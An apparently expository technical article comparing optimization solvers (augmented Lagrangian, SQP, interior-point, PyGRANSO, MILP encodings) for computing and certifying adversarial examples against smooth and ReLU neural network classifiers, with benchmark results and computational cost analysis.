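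L-BFGS approximates Newton's method with less memory and computation. Newton's method finds its step d by solving ∇²F(x) d = −∇F(x) for an objective F. For a color image with 224 × 224 pixels, the Hessian ∇²F(x) has 22.7 billion entries. The Newton step can also go uphill where the curvature is negative. In the example, Newton's method on the margin moves from x = 0 to x = 0.084, toward the peak.

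The BFGS method replaces the Hessian with an approximation B that it builds from gradients. After a step s that changes the gradient by y, it updates B so that Bs = y, and a suitable line search keeps B positive definite. The next step d solves Bd = −∇F(x), and it is always a descent direction because B is positive definite. L-BFGS, the limited-memory version, never stores B and computes d directly from the most recent pairs (s, y). Ten pairs for the same color image take about three million numbers.

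The penalty can make the search stop just short of an attack. With ρ = 10, a search on the right-hand side of the example ends at x = 0.943, where the margin is still 0.027. A larger ρ narrows the gap without closing it and makes the problem harder to solve numerically. One reason Liang and colleagues give for avoiding penalty methods is that these methods do not guarantee a solution that satisfies the original constraints.

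### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian method closes the gap by giving the constraint a multiplier λ as well as a penalty:

minimize ½‖x′ − x‖² + max(0, λ + ρm(x′))² / (2ρ)

After each minimization, the method replaces λ with max(0, λ + ρm(x′)) and minimizes again from the current point. In the example, with ρ fixed at 10 and λ starting at zero, the margins after the first, second and third rounds are 0.027, 0.0013 and 0.00007, and λ approaches 0.285. Each minimization can use L-BFGS or plain gradient steps.

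These margins approach zero from above, so the method needs a target slightly below zero to produce an attack. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) set this target at about −10⁻⁴. They attack classifiers of loan applications, network traffic and sensor readings, where the inputs have to satisfy certain relationships. For example, a debt-to-income ratio has to match the stated debt and income. Each relationship becomes a constraint with its own multiplier and penalty weight, and the constraint only has to be differentiable. The algorithm alternates between taking gradient steps on the perturbation and updating the multipliers.

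The main version of Nishad and colleagues' attack looks for a single perturbation that works on many inputs at once. Its success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method, depending on the dataset, and it ran at least 45 times faster than the most efficient earlier method. They also report strong gains for a version that attacks one input at a time.

### Sequential quadratic programming

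Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) keeps the constraints as constraints but simplifies them. At each iteration it replaces the objective with a quadratic model and every constraint with its tangent, and solves for the step d:

minimize ∇f(x)ᵀd + ½dᵀBd subject to cᵢ(x) + ∇cᵢ(x)ᵀd ≤ 0 for every i

Here B approximates the curvature of the objective and the constraints together, and is usually built by BFGS updates. If B is positive definite, the subproblem is convex and a quadratic programming solver solves it exactly. A line search then sets how much of the step to take. SLSQP, a version of this method in the Python library SciPy, rewrites the subproblem as a constrained least-squares problem. It stores B as a dense matrix, so it suits networks with few inputs.

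SQP converges quickly once it is near a solution. The minimum-distance form of the example minimizes ½x² subject to m(x) ≤ 0. Starting from x = 0.9, SQP moves to 0.9455, then 0.9511, then 0.9512, which is the nearest attack to four digits.

Farther away, the tangents can be poor approximations. At x = 0 the linearized constraint is 2.457 + 0.223d ≤ 0, which requires d to be about −11 or lower. The perturbation budget only allows d down to −1, so the subproblem has no solution. Practical SQP solvers therefore need a fallback, such as allowing violations of the linearized constraints but penalizing them in the objective.

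### Interior-point methods

IPOPT and Knitro use interior-point methods, which approach the limits gradually from inside. Slack variables first turn the problem into one with equality constraints h(x) = 0 and variables x ≥ 0. The solver then adds the barrier −μ Σ log xᵢ to the objective, which grows without bound as any variable approaches zero. The KKT conditions of this modified problem are

- ∇f(x) + Aλ − z = 0
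- h(x) = 0
- xᵢzᵢ = μ for every i

where the columns of A are the gradients of the constraints and z holds the multipliers of the lower limits. Newton's method on these equations, after eliminating z, gives one linear system per iteration:

(W + Σ) dₓ + A d_λ = −(∇f(x) + Aλ − μ/x)

Aᵀdₓ = −h(x)

W is the Hessian of f(x) + λᵀh(x), Σ is the diagonal matrix with entries zᵢ/xᵢ, and μ/x is the vector with entries μ/xᵢ. If W has too much negative curvature, IPOPT adds a multiple of the identity matrix to it to keep the step from heading toward a maximum, which happened with Newton's method above. The solver shortens any step that would make a variable negative, lowers μ, and repeats.

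The barrier for the two-neuron example is −μ log(1 − x²). It is flat at x = 0, so the search again moves left. The minimum on that side is at x = −0.87 for μ = 0.1 and at −0.97 for μ = 0.01, and it approaches −1 as μ goes to zero.

An interior-point method usually needs few iterations and handles thousands of inequality constraints without guessing which ones will be active at the solution. But it typically uses second derivatives and solves a large linear system at each iteration. The size of that system depends on how the optimization model represents the network. Parker and colleagues tested the effect of this representation on seven-layer digit classifiers with up to 8,192 neurons per hidden layer.

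### Starting from several points

From x = 0, every method that only moves downhill ends at x = −1, because the margin keeps rising from x = −1 to x = 0.10. Multi-start addresses this by running the solver from several random inputs within the budget and keeping the best result. In the example, a uniformly random start has a 45% chance of leading to the attack. The chance that every start misses it is about 5% with five independent starts and about 0.3% with ten.

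For a real network, nobody knows in advance how likely a starting point is to lead to an attack. If only one in a thousand does, the solver needs about 3,000 starts for a 95% chance of finding an attack. Repeated failure makes an easily found attack unlikely but doesn't rule out one that few starting points lead to.

This gap matters in *Optimization by Directional Attacks* (2025), which uses attack software to find improving directions in optimization problems that contain a neural network. Its theory assumes a solver that returns a successful attack whenever one exists. Existing solvers violate the theory's assumptions in four ways, and the paper offers remedies for all but this one.

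### PyGRANSO and constraint-folding

*NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2022) introduced PyGRANSO, a solver that only needs functions to be differentiable almost everywhere, so unlike IPOPT and Knitro, it can handle ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ distance as well as smooth functions. PyGRANSO is a PyTorch version of GRANSO, a MATLAB solver whose users had to derive and program every gradient by hand. The new version computes gradients automatically and can run on a GPU.

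The underlying method, BFGS-SQP, adds a slack sᵢ to each linearized constraint so that the subproblem always has a solution:

minimize ν∇f(x)ᵀd + Σ sᵢ + ½dᵀBd subject to cᵢ(x) + ∇cᵢ(x)ᵀd ≤ sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0

The weight ν balances the attack's objective against the constraint violations. If a linear model predicts that the step will remove too little of the violation, the solver computes a reference step with ν = 0, which ignores the objective apart from its curvature. It then lowers ν until the real step removes at least a fixed fraction of what the reference step would. The solver sets the step length with a line search and updates B with BFGS.

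Deciding when to stop is harder for functions with kinks, because the gradient need not shrink near a minimum. The slope of |x| stays at −1 or +1 however close x gets to zero. So PyGRANSO combines the gradients from several recent points and looks for the weighted average that gives the smallest step. For |x|, equal weights on −1 and +1 give a step of zero. The solver stops when the length of this step and the total constraint violation are both below their tolerances. If it runs out of iterations first, the user can judge from these two values how far it was from finishing.

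PyGRANSO was slow and often ended at poor solutions when applied directly to attacks. Liang and colleagues attributed much of this to the number of constraints. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, has 3,072 pixel values, each with an upper and a lower limit, which gives 6,144 constraints. An ℓ∞ budget adds another 6,144, and every constraint enlarges the solver's subproblems.

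Constraint-folding merges them. The inequality cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 is equivalent to max(cᵢ(x), 0) ≤ 0, and a whole group of such inequalities is equivalent to

‖(max(c₁(x), 0), …, max(c_q(x), 0))‖₂ ≤ 0

This single constraint has a kink at the edge of the allowed region, which PyGRANSO can handle. An interior-point method could not use it, because no input satisfies it strictly. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) show the effect in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, an earlier version of the work, on one ℓ∞ attack with a 600-second limit. The attack finished in time only when they wrote the budget as separate pixel limits and then folded them.

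The gradient of the ℓ∞ distance involves only the pixels with the largest change, so each iteration might adjust only a few pixels if the pixel limits aren't written out first.

Liang and colleagues also use two other techniques:

- They cap the loss. Once the wrong class leads by 0.01, a larger lead brings no further gain, so the solver can concentrate on meeting the constraints.
- They run multi-start in two stages. Ten random starts get a few dozen iterations each, and only the most promising one continues, for up to 400 iterations in the margin form and several thousand in the minimum-distance form.

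### Results against AutoAttack

Liang and colleagues compared PyGRANSO with three attacks from AutoAttack, a widely used package for testing robustness, but not with the whole package. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step sizes, FAB searches for the closest adversarial example by repeatedly linearizing the decision boundary, and Square uses random search without gradients.

By default, APGD and FAB make five runs of 100 iterations each. The team raised the limit to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and to 1,000 on 85 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Both methods often found their best point only after the default limit, and the number of iterations needed varied widely between images. For some images, even the raised limits may have been too low. However, these iteration counts show when the best objective value was reached, so some of APGD's late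 gains may only have strengthened an attack that had already succeeded.

The following table gives robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. APGD and PyGRANSO each combine their results from two losses, the negative margin and the cross-entropy loss used in training.

| Images and budget | No attack | APGD | PyGRANSO | Square | APGD and PyGRANSO together |
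|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₁, 12 | 73.29% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 2.28% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 94.61% | 80.92% | 80.87% | 87.9% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 90.81% | 67.33% | 68.17% | 71.6% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ₂, 4.7 | 75.04% | 40.86% | 40.60% | 63.1% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 75.04% | 45.20% | 47.72% | 59.9% | 45.12% |

PyGRANSO was slightly stronger than APGD for ℓ₂ budgets and weaker for ℓ∞ budgets. Adding it to APGD lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.40 percentage points, so the general-purpose solver found few attacks on these networks that a well-tuned PGD had missed. It took roughly ten times as long as APGD. All the networks were adversarially trained, and the comparison does not separate smooth networks from ReLU networks.

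The choice of loss mattered much more than the choice of solver. For the ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, PyGRANSO lowered accuracy to 68.20% with the margin loss but only to 88.71% with cross-entropy. The 2022 version, which capped cross-entropy at 10 instead of about 2.3 and differed in other ways, had reached 73.6% with that loss on the same network and budget. Liang and colleagues attribute the weak cross-entropy result to poor scaling, because the gradient of cross-entropy grows with the loss and can overwhelm the constraints.

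The minimum-distance form suits PyGRANSO better. For ℓ₁, it found adversarial examples at an average distance of 12.02 on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.92 for FAB, and 408.1 on ImageNet-100, compared with 435.4 for FAB. For ℓ₂ and ℓ∞, the averages were nearly equal. PyGRANSO was also faster on average than FAB in every case except ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. The difference between the two solvers' distances varied greatly from image to image, so at least one solver often found a distance well above the true minimum. Each distance is an upper bound on the robustness radius, so a tester can run both solvers and keep the smaller distance.

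PyGRANSO's clearest advantage is with distances for which PGD has no easy projection, such as a perceptual distance, which compares two images by the activations they produce inside a pretrained network. With a budget of 0.5 on ImageNet-100 and the margin as the loss, PyGRANSO succeeded on every image without violating the budget. The best of three specialized attacks succeeded on 97.0%, and one based on projected gradients succeeded on 38.5%. The budget was generous, since PyGRANSO found attacks at distances much smaller than 0.5 for all 85 images tested.

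Liang and colleagues also tested the solver's consistency on 60 CIFAR-10 images, using the uncommon ℓ₁.₅ and ℓ₈ distances. They first searched for the closest attack on each image, then ran the margin form with budgets of 0.8 and 1.2 times the distance found. If both searches were perfect, the second would always fail at the smaller budget and always succeed at the larger one. At the smaller budget, it succeeded on 1.7% of images for ℓ₁.₅ and 6.7% for ℓ₈, so the first search had missed closer attacks. At the larger budget, the second search failed on 13% of images for ℓ₁.₅ and 1% for ℓ₈, even though the first had found an attack within that budget.

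The team set both tolerances to 10⁻² when measuring running times and found that tighter values improved the objective only marginally. But with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, a violation of 0.01 in one pixel exceeds the budget by a third. Clipping the result back into the budget and running the network again shows whether the attack is genuine.

### When a local solution is provably the best one

For smooth networks, a bound on the curvature can sometimes turn a local solution into a proven global one. In their version for the minimum-distance form, Singla and Feizi minimize the distance plus a weighted margin:

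½‖x′ − x‖² + ηm(x′)

The distance term has curvature 1 in every direction. If the eigenvalues of the margin's Hessian are never below −a, the distance term plus η times the margin is convex for every η between 0 and 1/a, and a downhill method finds its global minimum.

Suppose that for some such η the minimizer lies on the decision boundary, where m = 0. At every boundary point, the formula then reduces to half the squared distance from x. No boundary point can have a lower value than the minimizer, so none is closer to x.

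The algorithm searches for the right η by bisection. If the margin at the minimum is still positive, it raises η, and otherwise it lowers η. It tries up to 30 values and takes up to 20 gradient-based steps for each, so a full run needs at most about 600 gradients.

How often the proof succeeds depends almost entirely on training. Singla and Feizi trained sigmoid networks on handwritten digits with and without a penalty on their curvature bound:

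| Layers | Curvature penalty | Test accuracy | Lowest margin within ℓ₂ radius 0.5 proven | Closest attack proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 98.77% | 5.05% | 2.24% |
| 2 | yes | 98.30% | 100% | 44.17% |
| 3 | no | 98.52% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 3 | yes | 97.60% | 100% | 22.59% |
| 4 | no | 98.22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 | yes | 95.24% | 100% | 19.53% |

The shares of 44%, 23% and 20% given earlier thus apply only to networks trained for low curvature. An attacker targeting an ordinary deep network can almost never use this proof. The results also cover only one wrong class per image, the one with the second-largest logit, and another wrong class could be closer.

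In the two-neuron example, the curvature bound is a = 30.8, so η can be at most 0.032. The minimum then stays close to x = 0, far from the boundary. It is still enough to prove that no attack lies within a distance of 0.399, while the nearest one is at 0.951. A tighter bound would not let the method reach the boundary, because that requires η = 0.285, the multiplier that the augmented Lagrangian approached. Convexity at that value requires a curvature no lower than −3.5, but the actual curvature at x = 0.5 is −15.4.

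Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the iterative search with closed formulas, one of which proves that an attack exists. Let g be the gradient of the margin at a correctly classified input and L a bound on the size of the curvature. If ‖g‖² ≥ 2Lm, then moving against the gradient by a distance of

r = (‖g‖ − √(‖g‖² − 2Lm)) / L

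brings the margin to zero or below. In the example, the condition fails badly at x = 0, where the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 151. From x = 0.9 it holds, and the formula gives an attack at x = 0.957.

On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained for low curvature, with an ℓ₂ budget of 36/255, this formula proved attacks on 645 of the 10,000 test images. Ordinary PGD found attacks on 773, lowering accuracy from 56.19% to 48.46%. A matching formula for safety proved that 47.16% of the images were classified correctly and had no attack within the budget. At most 903 correctly classified images were therefore vulnerable, and PGD had found attacks on at least about 86% of them. This is strong evidence that local search works well on this network, but the network's training made the search easy.

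Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, use the exact Hessian at the center of the region and bound how fast it can change. This leaves an error proportional to the cube of the distance from the center. In the two-neuron example, the Hessian's largest possible rate of change is 320. Within 0.1 of the clean input, the new bound proves a margin of at least 2.37, compared with 2.28 from the gradient and the curvature bound alone. Over the full budget of 1, the new bound gives −52 and the older one −13, so neither is useful. Because the extra derivative helps on small regions, the method combines well with a search that splits the input space.

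Training for low curvature can help to get provable answers, but a flatter activation could also make the network easier to attack. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks were most robust when the largest second derivative of the activation was between 4 and 10, and less robust when it was lower or higher. The largest second derivative of tanh is 0.77, which is already below this range.

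## What a local nonlinear solve costs

At every iteration, a local solver evaluates the network and its derivatives at the current point and solves a linear system to find the next step. How long each operation takes depends largely on how the optimization model represents the network. On one digit classifier with 5 million parameters, IPOPT needed more than three hours for one formulation of an attack and ten seconds for another formulation of the same attack.

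### Two ways to write the same network

The full-space formulation, used above for the two-neuron example, gives each neuron an input variable and an output variable. For a network of L layers, its constraints are:

- zₗ = Wₗ yₗ₋₁ + bₗ, for l = 1, …, L
- yₗ = σₗ(zₗ), for l = 1, …, L

The reduced-space formulation keeps only the network's input x and output y as variables and connects them with a single vector equation:

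y = NN(x)

Here NN is the whole network, with every layer nested inside the next. The two-neuron example has five variables and four equations in full space, but only two variables (x and the margin) and one equation in reduced space.

The table gives the counts for a network with n inputs, q outputs, N neurons and K weights. The Jacobian contains the first derivatives of the constraints, and the Hessian contains the second derivatives of the Lagrangian, which is the objective plus the constraints weighted by their multipliers. The Hessian is symmetric, so the counts include only half of it. The numbers are for an attack on a digit classifier and include extra variables and constraints for the ℓ₁ distance.

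| | Full-space | With 274 million parameters | Reduced-space | With any number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | n + 2N | 84,000 | n + q | 2,000 |
| Equality constraints | 2N | 82,000 | q | 805 |
| Jacobian entries | K + 3N | 275 million | q(n + 1) | 10,000 |
| Hessian entries | N | 40,000 | n(n + 1)/2 | 307,000 |

In the full-space formulation, every weight is an entry in the Jacobian, so the problem grows with the network. The Hessian stays sparse because each tanh or sigmoid is a nonlinear function of only one variable. In the reduced-space formulation, adding layers does not change the problem's size, but the Hessian is dense because changing one pixel can alter the effect of changing any other.

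IPOPT needs only the network's values and derivatives at particular points, not a formula for NN. *MathOptAI.jl* (Dowson, Parker and Bent, 2025) calls this arrangement a gray box and provides software for it. PyTorch evaluates the network, on a GPU if one is available, while the solver runs on the CPU.

Writing the reduced-space equation out as a formula is slow and memory-intensive. *Formulations and scalability of neural network surrogates in nonlinear optimization problems* (Parker, Dowson and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach on the power grid problem with JuMP, a general-purpose modeling language that expands every matrix product into a sum of scalar products. A network with only 25,000 parameters took 1,125 seconds, 97% of which was spent on the Hessian. A network with 578,000 parameters exceeded the memory limit, but the same network took 11 seconds as a gray box.

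The solver needs the sum of the outputs' Hessians, weighted by the multipliers λ. A digit classifier has ten outputs, so the obvious method computes ten 784 × 784 matrices and adds them up with those weights. In 2025, Parker and colleagues instead attached the multipliers to the network as one more linear layer. The network then outputs a single number, λᵀNN(x), which PyTorch differentiates twice to get the weighted sum directly.

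### The Los Alamos experiments

That study, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the two formulations on six classifiers of handwritten digits. Each has seven layers, a final softmax and a test accuracy of at least 95%. The largest uses sigmoid activations and the others use tanh. The attack is the ℓ₁ minimum-distance problem described earlier, in which the target digit must score at least 0.6.

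IPOPT always ran on a CPU, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and a five-hour limit. The runs in the last column evaluated the network on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Iteration counts are in parentheses.

| Parameters | Full-space, CPU | Reduced-space, CPU | Reduced-space, CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167,000 | 19 s (290) | 3 s (28) | 2 s (28) |
| 1 million | 348 s (1,157) | 4 s (43) | 4 s (43) |
| 5 million | 11,536 s (2,110) | 10 s (77) | 5 s (67) |
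| 18 million | over 5 hours | 63 s (147) | 12 s (149) |
| 70 million | no result given | 58 s (80) | 8 s (82) |
| 274 million | no result given | 45 s (31) | 3 s (28) |

From the first row to the third, the network grows 30-fold and the full-space time grows about 600-fold. On the 5-million-parameter network, the full-space run took 27 times as many iterations as the reduced-space run on a CPU, and each iteration took about 42 times as long. On the smallest network, a full-space iteration was faster than a reduced-space one, at 0.07 seconds against 0.1, but the run needed ten times as many iterations. Parker and colleagues note that the difference in iteration counts has no theoretical explanation yet, although other researchers have seen it in other applications.

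With the GPU, an iteration took about 0.1 seconds or less on every network, even though the number of parameters varied 1,600-fold. The attack on the largest network was faster than the one on the 18-million-parameter network because it needed 28 iterations instead of 149.

The two formulations did not always find the same attack. On the 5-million-parameter network, the full-space run ended at a distance of 6.1 and the reduced-space runs at 5.9. Both formulations describe the same problem, so 6.1 is not the minimum, and 5.9 may not be either. On the 18-million-parameter network, moving the evaluations from the CPU to the GPU changed the reported distance from 4.7 to 4.8, probably because small rounding differences changed the path of the search. Such differences are normal for a local solver on a non-convex problem. The study reports one result per network and setup, so it doesn't show how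 much the times or distances vary between images.

The power grid problem shows a similar pattern in running time. With a network of 15,000 parameters, the full-space formulation took 4 seconds and the reduced-space formulation took 7 on a CPU. With 4 million parameters, the full-space formulation took 8,858 seconds and the reduced-space formulation took 3. The reduced-space formulation handled a network with 592 million parameters in 144 seconds on a CPU and 3 seconds with the GPU. Every run that finished on this problem reached the same generation cost.

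### Factorization in one formulation, derivatives in the other

On the 5-million-parameter classifier, the full-space run spent more than 99% of its time inside IPOPT and almost none evaluating the network. The likely cause is factorization, which splits the matrix of the linear system into triangular factors that make the system easier to solve. On the grid problem with 4 million parameters, factorization took 96% of the time, according to IPOPT's log.

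Parker, Garcia and Bent (2026), in *Exploiting block triangular submatrices in KKT systems*, attribute the long factorization time to fill-in, the new nonzero entries created when a sparse matrix is factored. For the classifier with 18 million parameters, the matrix has 44,000 rows and 18 million nonzero entries. MA57, a standard factorization code, produces factors with 65 million entries, using 177 billion arithmetic operations. This took about 12.5 seconds on a single processor, and the solver has to repeat the factorization at every iteration.

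Their alternative eliminates the neurons' variables layer by layer, which causes no fill-in because each layer depends only on the one before it. The remaining system has about 3,000 rows and takes 168 million operations to factor, about a thousandth of the original number. But building this system requires passing the effects of the 784 pixels through the network, which accounts for 70% of the new method's factorization time. Computing the Hessian in the reduced-space formulation involves much the same work.

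Overall, the new method was 2.9 times as fast as MA57 on this classifier and 15 times as fast as a similar code, MA86, on a grid network with 15 million parameters and only 117 inputs. On the 1-million-parameter classifier, it was four times slower than MA57. The new method doesn't reduce the number of iterations, and each one takes about 4.4 seconds on the 18-million-parameter classifier, so 2,000 full-space iterations would still take almost two and a half hours.

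In reduced space, the linear system is small, and computing derivatives takes most of the time. For the 274-million-parameter classifier on a CPU, the Hessian took 81% of the time, the Jacobian 13%, the network's outputs 5% and the solver itself 1%. Automatic differentiation typically builds a Hessian by computing its product with each of n directions, here 784, and each product takes as long as a few passes through the network. One pass through this network takes about 550 million operations, so one Hessian takes on the order of a trillion. Most of these operations are in large matrix multiplications, which a GPU does quickly. Using a GPU cut the total time from 45 seconds to 3 and the Hessian's share to 72%.

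### The Hessian of a larger image

The size of the reduced-space Hessian doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but it grows with the square of the number of inputs, n. The table's figures are calculated assuming 8 bytes per matrix entry (double precision) and about n³/3 operations to factor a dense symmetric n × n matrix.

| Image | Inputs | Hessian entries | Memory | Operations to factor |
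|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, gray | 784 | 307,720 | 2.5 MB | 160 million |
| 32 × 32, color | 3,072 | 4.7 million | 38 MB | 10 billion |
| 64 × 64, color | 12,288 | 75.5 million | 604 MB | 620 billion |
| 224 × 224, color | 150,528 | 11.3 billion | 90.6 GB | 1,100 trillion |

The largest image has 192 times as many inputs as a digit image, so its Hessian has about 37,000 times as many entries and takes about 7 million times as many operations to factor. The Hessian alone would need more than twice the 40 GB of memory on the GPU used at Los Alamos, and computing it would take 150,528 Hessian-vector products at every iteration.

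For small color photographs such as those in CIFAR-10, the Hessian takes only 38 MB, so exact second derivatives look practical. The Los Alamos experiments don't test this, because none of their networks has more than 784 inputs. Parker and colleagues leave larger inputs and outputs to future work, partly to find out when moving data between the CPU and the GPU becomes the bottleneck.

### Doing without the exact Hessian

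Limited-memory quasi-Newton methods such as L-BFGS avoid storing the dense matrix. For the 224 × 224 image, ten pairs of vectors take up about 24 MB instead of 90.6 GB. IPOPT has this method built in. Ipopt's *Special Features* documentation generally recommends exact second derivatives because they usually mean fewer iterations and a more robust solver, but it names dense Hessians as a possible exception.

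The 2024 study by Parker and colleagues measured the difference on the power grid problem with 592 million parameters:

| Hessian | Iterations | CPU | CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 42 | 748 s | 15 s |
| Quasi-Newton | 56 | 17 s | 1 s |

The approximation needed 14 more iterations, but each one was about 60 times as fast on the CPU. The grid problem took 0.4 seconds to solve without a neural network, and the fastest solve with this network took about 2.5 times as long. In 2025, solving with the exact Hessian took only 144 seconds on a CPU and 3 seconds with a GPU. By then the team was differentiating the weighted sum of the outputs directly, but it had also changed computers, so we can't tell from the two studies how much the new technique contributed.

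The number of iterations can rise much more than this. *Limited-memory BFGS*, a tutorial for the solver MadNLP, gives an example that places ten electrons on a sphere, which takes 21 iterations with the exact Hessian and 93 with L-BFGS. Increasing the method's memory from 6 past steps to 20 lowers the count to 60. L-BFGS only has information about curvature along its recent steps. Its approximation is also positive definite, so it cannot represent the directions in which the margin curves downward.

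Hessian-free methods keep the exact curvature but never store the matrix. Automatic differentiation multiplies the Hessian by one vector at a time, in a small multiple of the time for a gradient, and an iterative method solves the linear system using only these products. Without a factorization, the solver gives up two things:

- **Predictable work per step.** The linear systems in interior-point methods become ill-conditioned, so an iterative method may need many products to solve one. Parker, Garcia and Bent give this as the reason why such methods are less popular in interior-point solvers, especially for non-convex problems.
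- **A check for negative curvature.** A factorization reveals how many eigenvalues of the system's matrix are positive and how many are negative. By default, IPOPT uses these counts to decide when to correct the Hessian, although it also offers a test that does without them.

The solver Knitro accepts Hessian-vector products, except with the interior-point algorithm that factors the system directly, according to FICO's reference page *XKTR_PARAM_HESSOPT*. ipax, an interior-point solver for PyTorch and JAX, uses L-BFGS by default and offers exact Hessian-vector products as an option.

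### Other ways to move the bottleneck

A GPU can also speed up the factorization itself. On the largest power-flow problem tested in *MadNCL* (2025), the paper's solver ran six times as fast on a GPU as MadNLP did on a CPU, mainly because of faster linear algebra. MadNLP's GPU version was even faster. The test problems contain no neural networks, so the result doesn't show how much a GPU would help with the fill-in from dense weight matrices.

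In *DCEmbed*, Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues (2026) present a local method for ReLU networks that needs no binary variables for the activations. They write the network as the difference of two convex functions, replace one of these functions with a linear approximation, solve the simpler subproblem, and repeat from the new point. Each hidden neuron adds one continuous variable and two linear inequalities. If the rest of the model is convex, each subproblem is convex too.

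Solving this sequence of subproblems now takes most of the time. In a test with 30 copies of a network in one optimization problem, DCEmbed made faster progress than projected gradient descent on most networks. Its lead shrank as the networks grew, and projected gradient descent did better at the largest width and slightly better at the greatest depth. DCEmbed has no guarantee of convergence or optimality, and its linear inequalities require ReLU's piecewise linearity, so they do not apply to tanh.

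### Which costs are avoidable

Attacks on smooth networks can take hours to compute because the full-space formulation treats every hidden neuron as a variable. On the 5-million-parameter classifier, removing these variables made the same solver more than a thousand times as fast, even without a GPU. Using exact second derivatives with many inputs adds a separate computational burden, because the Hessian is dense. Quasi-Newton methods avoid this burden but take more iterations and converge less reliably.

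A local nonlinear search must evaluate the network and its gradients at each iteration, and the time this takes is multiplied by the number of searches. A thorough attack on one digit might try all nine wrong classes from ten starting points each. At 3 seconds per search, these 90 searches would take four and a half minutes.

The gray box is fast, but it works only with local solvers. A global solver needs the network's equations to construct relaxations that hold over a whole region, and the gray box provides only values and derivatives at individual points.

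## Replacing smooth activations with straight-line pieces

Unlike a local search, a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver can provide a guarantee, because it keeps a lower bound on the margin as well as the best attack found so far. These solvers also find attacks on ReLU networks effectively. *ReLUSyn* (Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) formulated attacks on an artificial pancreas controller, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, as a MILP and found about 7,000 in under a second. If the MILP has no solution, no such attack exists.

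Tanh, sigmoid and GELU have no exact MILP form, but straight-line pieces can approximate any of them as closely as the modeler likes. If the modeler knows the largest gap between the pieces and the curve, the MILP can still give a guarantee for the original network.

### Encoding the pieces

Breakpoints v₀ < v₁ < … < v_κ divide the range of a neuron's input z into κ pieces. On piece i, the line sᵢz + cᵢ replaces the activation. The most direct encoding uses one binary variable βᵢ per piece and a separate copy zᵢ of the input for each:

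- Σ βᵢ = 1
- vᵢ₋₁βᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ vᵢβᵢ for every i
- z = Σ zᵢ and y = Σ (sᵢzᵢ + cᵢβᵢ)

Exactly one βᵢ equals 1. The second line sets every other copy to zero, so y follows the line of the chosen piece.

Another encoding puts a weight λₚ ≥ 0 on each breakpoint. The weights add up to one, with z = Σ λₚvₚ and y = Σ λₚσ(vₚ). At most two weights may be nonzero, and they must belong to consecutive breakpoints, so that (z, y) lies on the segment between them. These weights form a special ordered set of type 2, which solvers can branch on directly by picking a breakpoint and setting all the weights on one side of it to zero.

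A logarithmic encoding enforces the same condition with only log₂κ binaries, rounded up. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, give each piece a binary code that differs from the next piece's code in exactly one digit. Four pieces get the codes 00, 01, 11 and 10, and two binaries g₁ and g₂ hold the digits:

- λ₃ + λ₄ ≤ g₁ and λ₀ + λ₁ ≤ 1 − g₁
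- λ₂ ≤ g₂ and λ₀ + λ₄ ≤ 1 − g₂

For the code 01, these constraints set λ₃, λ₄ and λ₀ to zero. Only λ₁ and λ₂ remain, so z lies on the second piece. The order of the codes matters because ordinary counting (00, 01, 10, 11) changes both digits between the second piece and the third. The same recipe would then leave λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ all free for the code 00, and the point (z, y) could leave the curve.

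The logarithmic encoding uses fewer binary variables but more continuous ones. In Li and colleagues' model of a sigmoid digit classifier with 64 pieces per neuron, it reduces the binary variables from 3,072 to 288 but increases the continuous variables from 112 to 3,184 and the constraints from 250 to 826.

In all three encodings, the solver starts from a relaxation that allows fractional binaries, and adding more pieces barely tightens it. The relaxation allows every point in the convex hull of the breakpoints, so for tanh on [−4, 4] it allows any output from about −0.41 to 0.41 at z = 0, even with a thousand pieces. Finer pieces help only after the solver has branched on the binaries.

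### Approximation and enclosure

If the pieces join points on the curve, the MILP describes a slightly different network. Any attack the solver finds must be checked on the true network, and if the solver finds none, the true network may still have one.

The MILP can miss a real attack, as it does in the two-neuron example, where the nearest attack is at x = 0.951. If both neurons have breakpoints at the odd numbers from −7 to 7 and the budget is 0.96, the lowest margin of the approximated network is 0.040, so the MILP finds no attack. But the true margin at x = 0.96 is −0.029, so that input is an attack within the budget.

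An enclosure avoids this error by keeping y between piecewise-linear lower and upper bounds on the activation. The solver's search then always includes the true network's behavior, so an answer of "no attack" proves that none exists. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a piecewise-linear MILP encoding of sigmoid and tanh as sound, which is true only if the pieces enclose the curve rather than just approximate it.

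Widening each piece in the example by its own largest error gives an enclosure. With a budget of 0.96, the lower bound on the margin is −0.08, at x = 0.96, and running the true network at that point confirms the attack. With a budget of 0.95, the lower bound is −0.04, but the true margin at the solver's candidate is 0.004, so the candidate is spurious and the attacker still doesn't know whether an attack exists.

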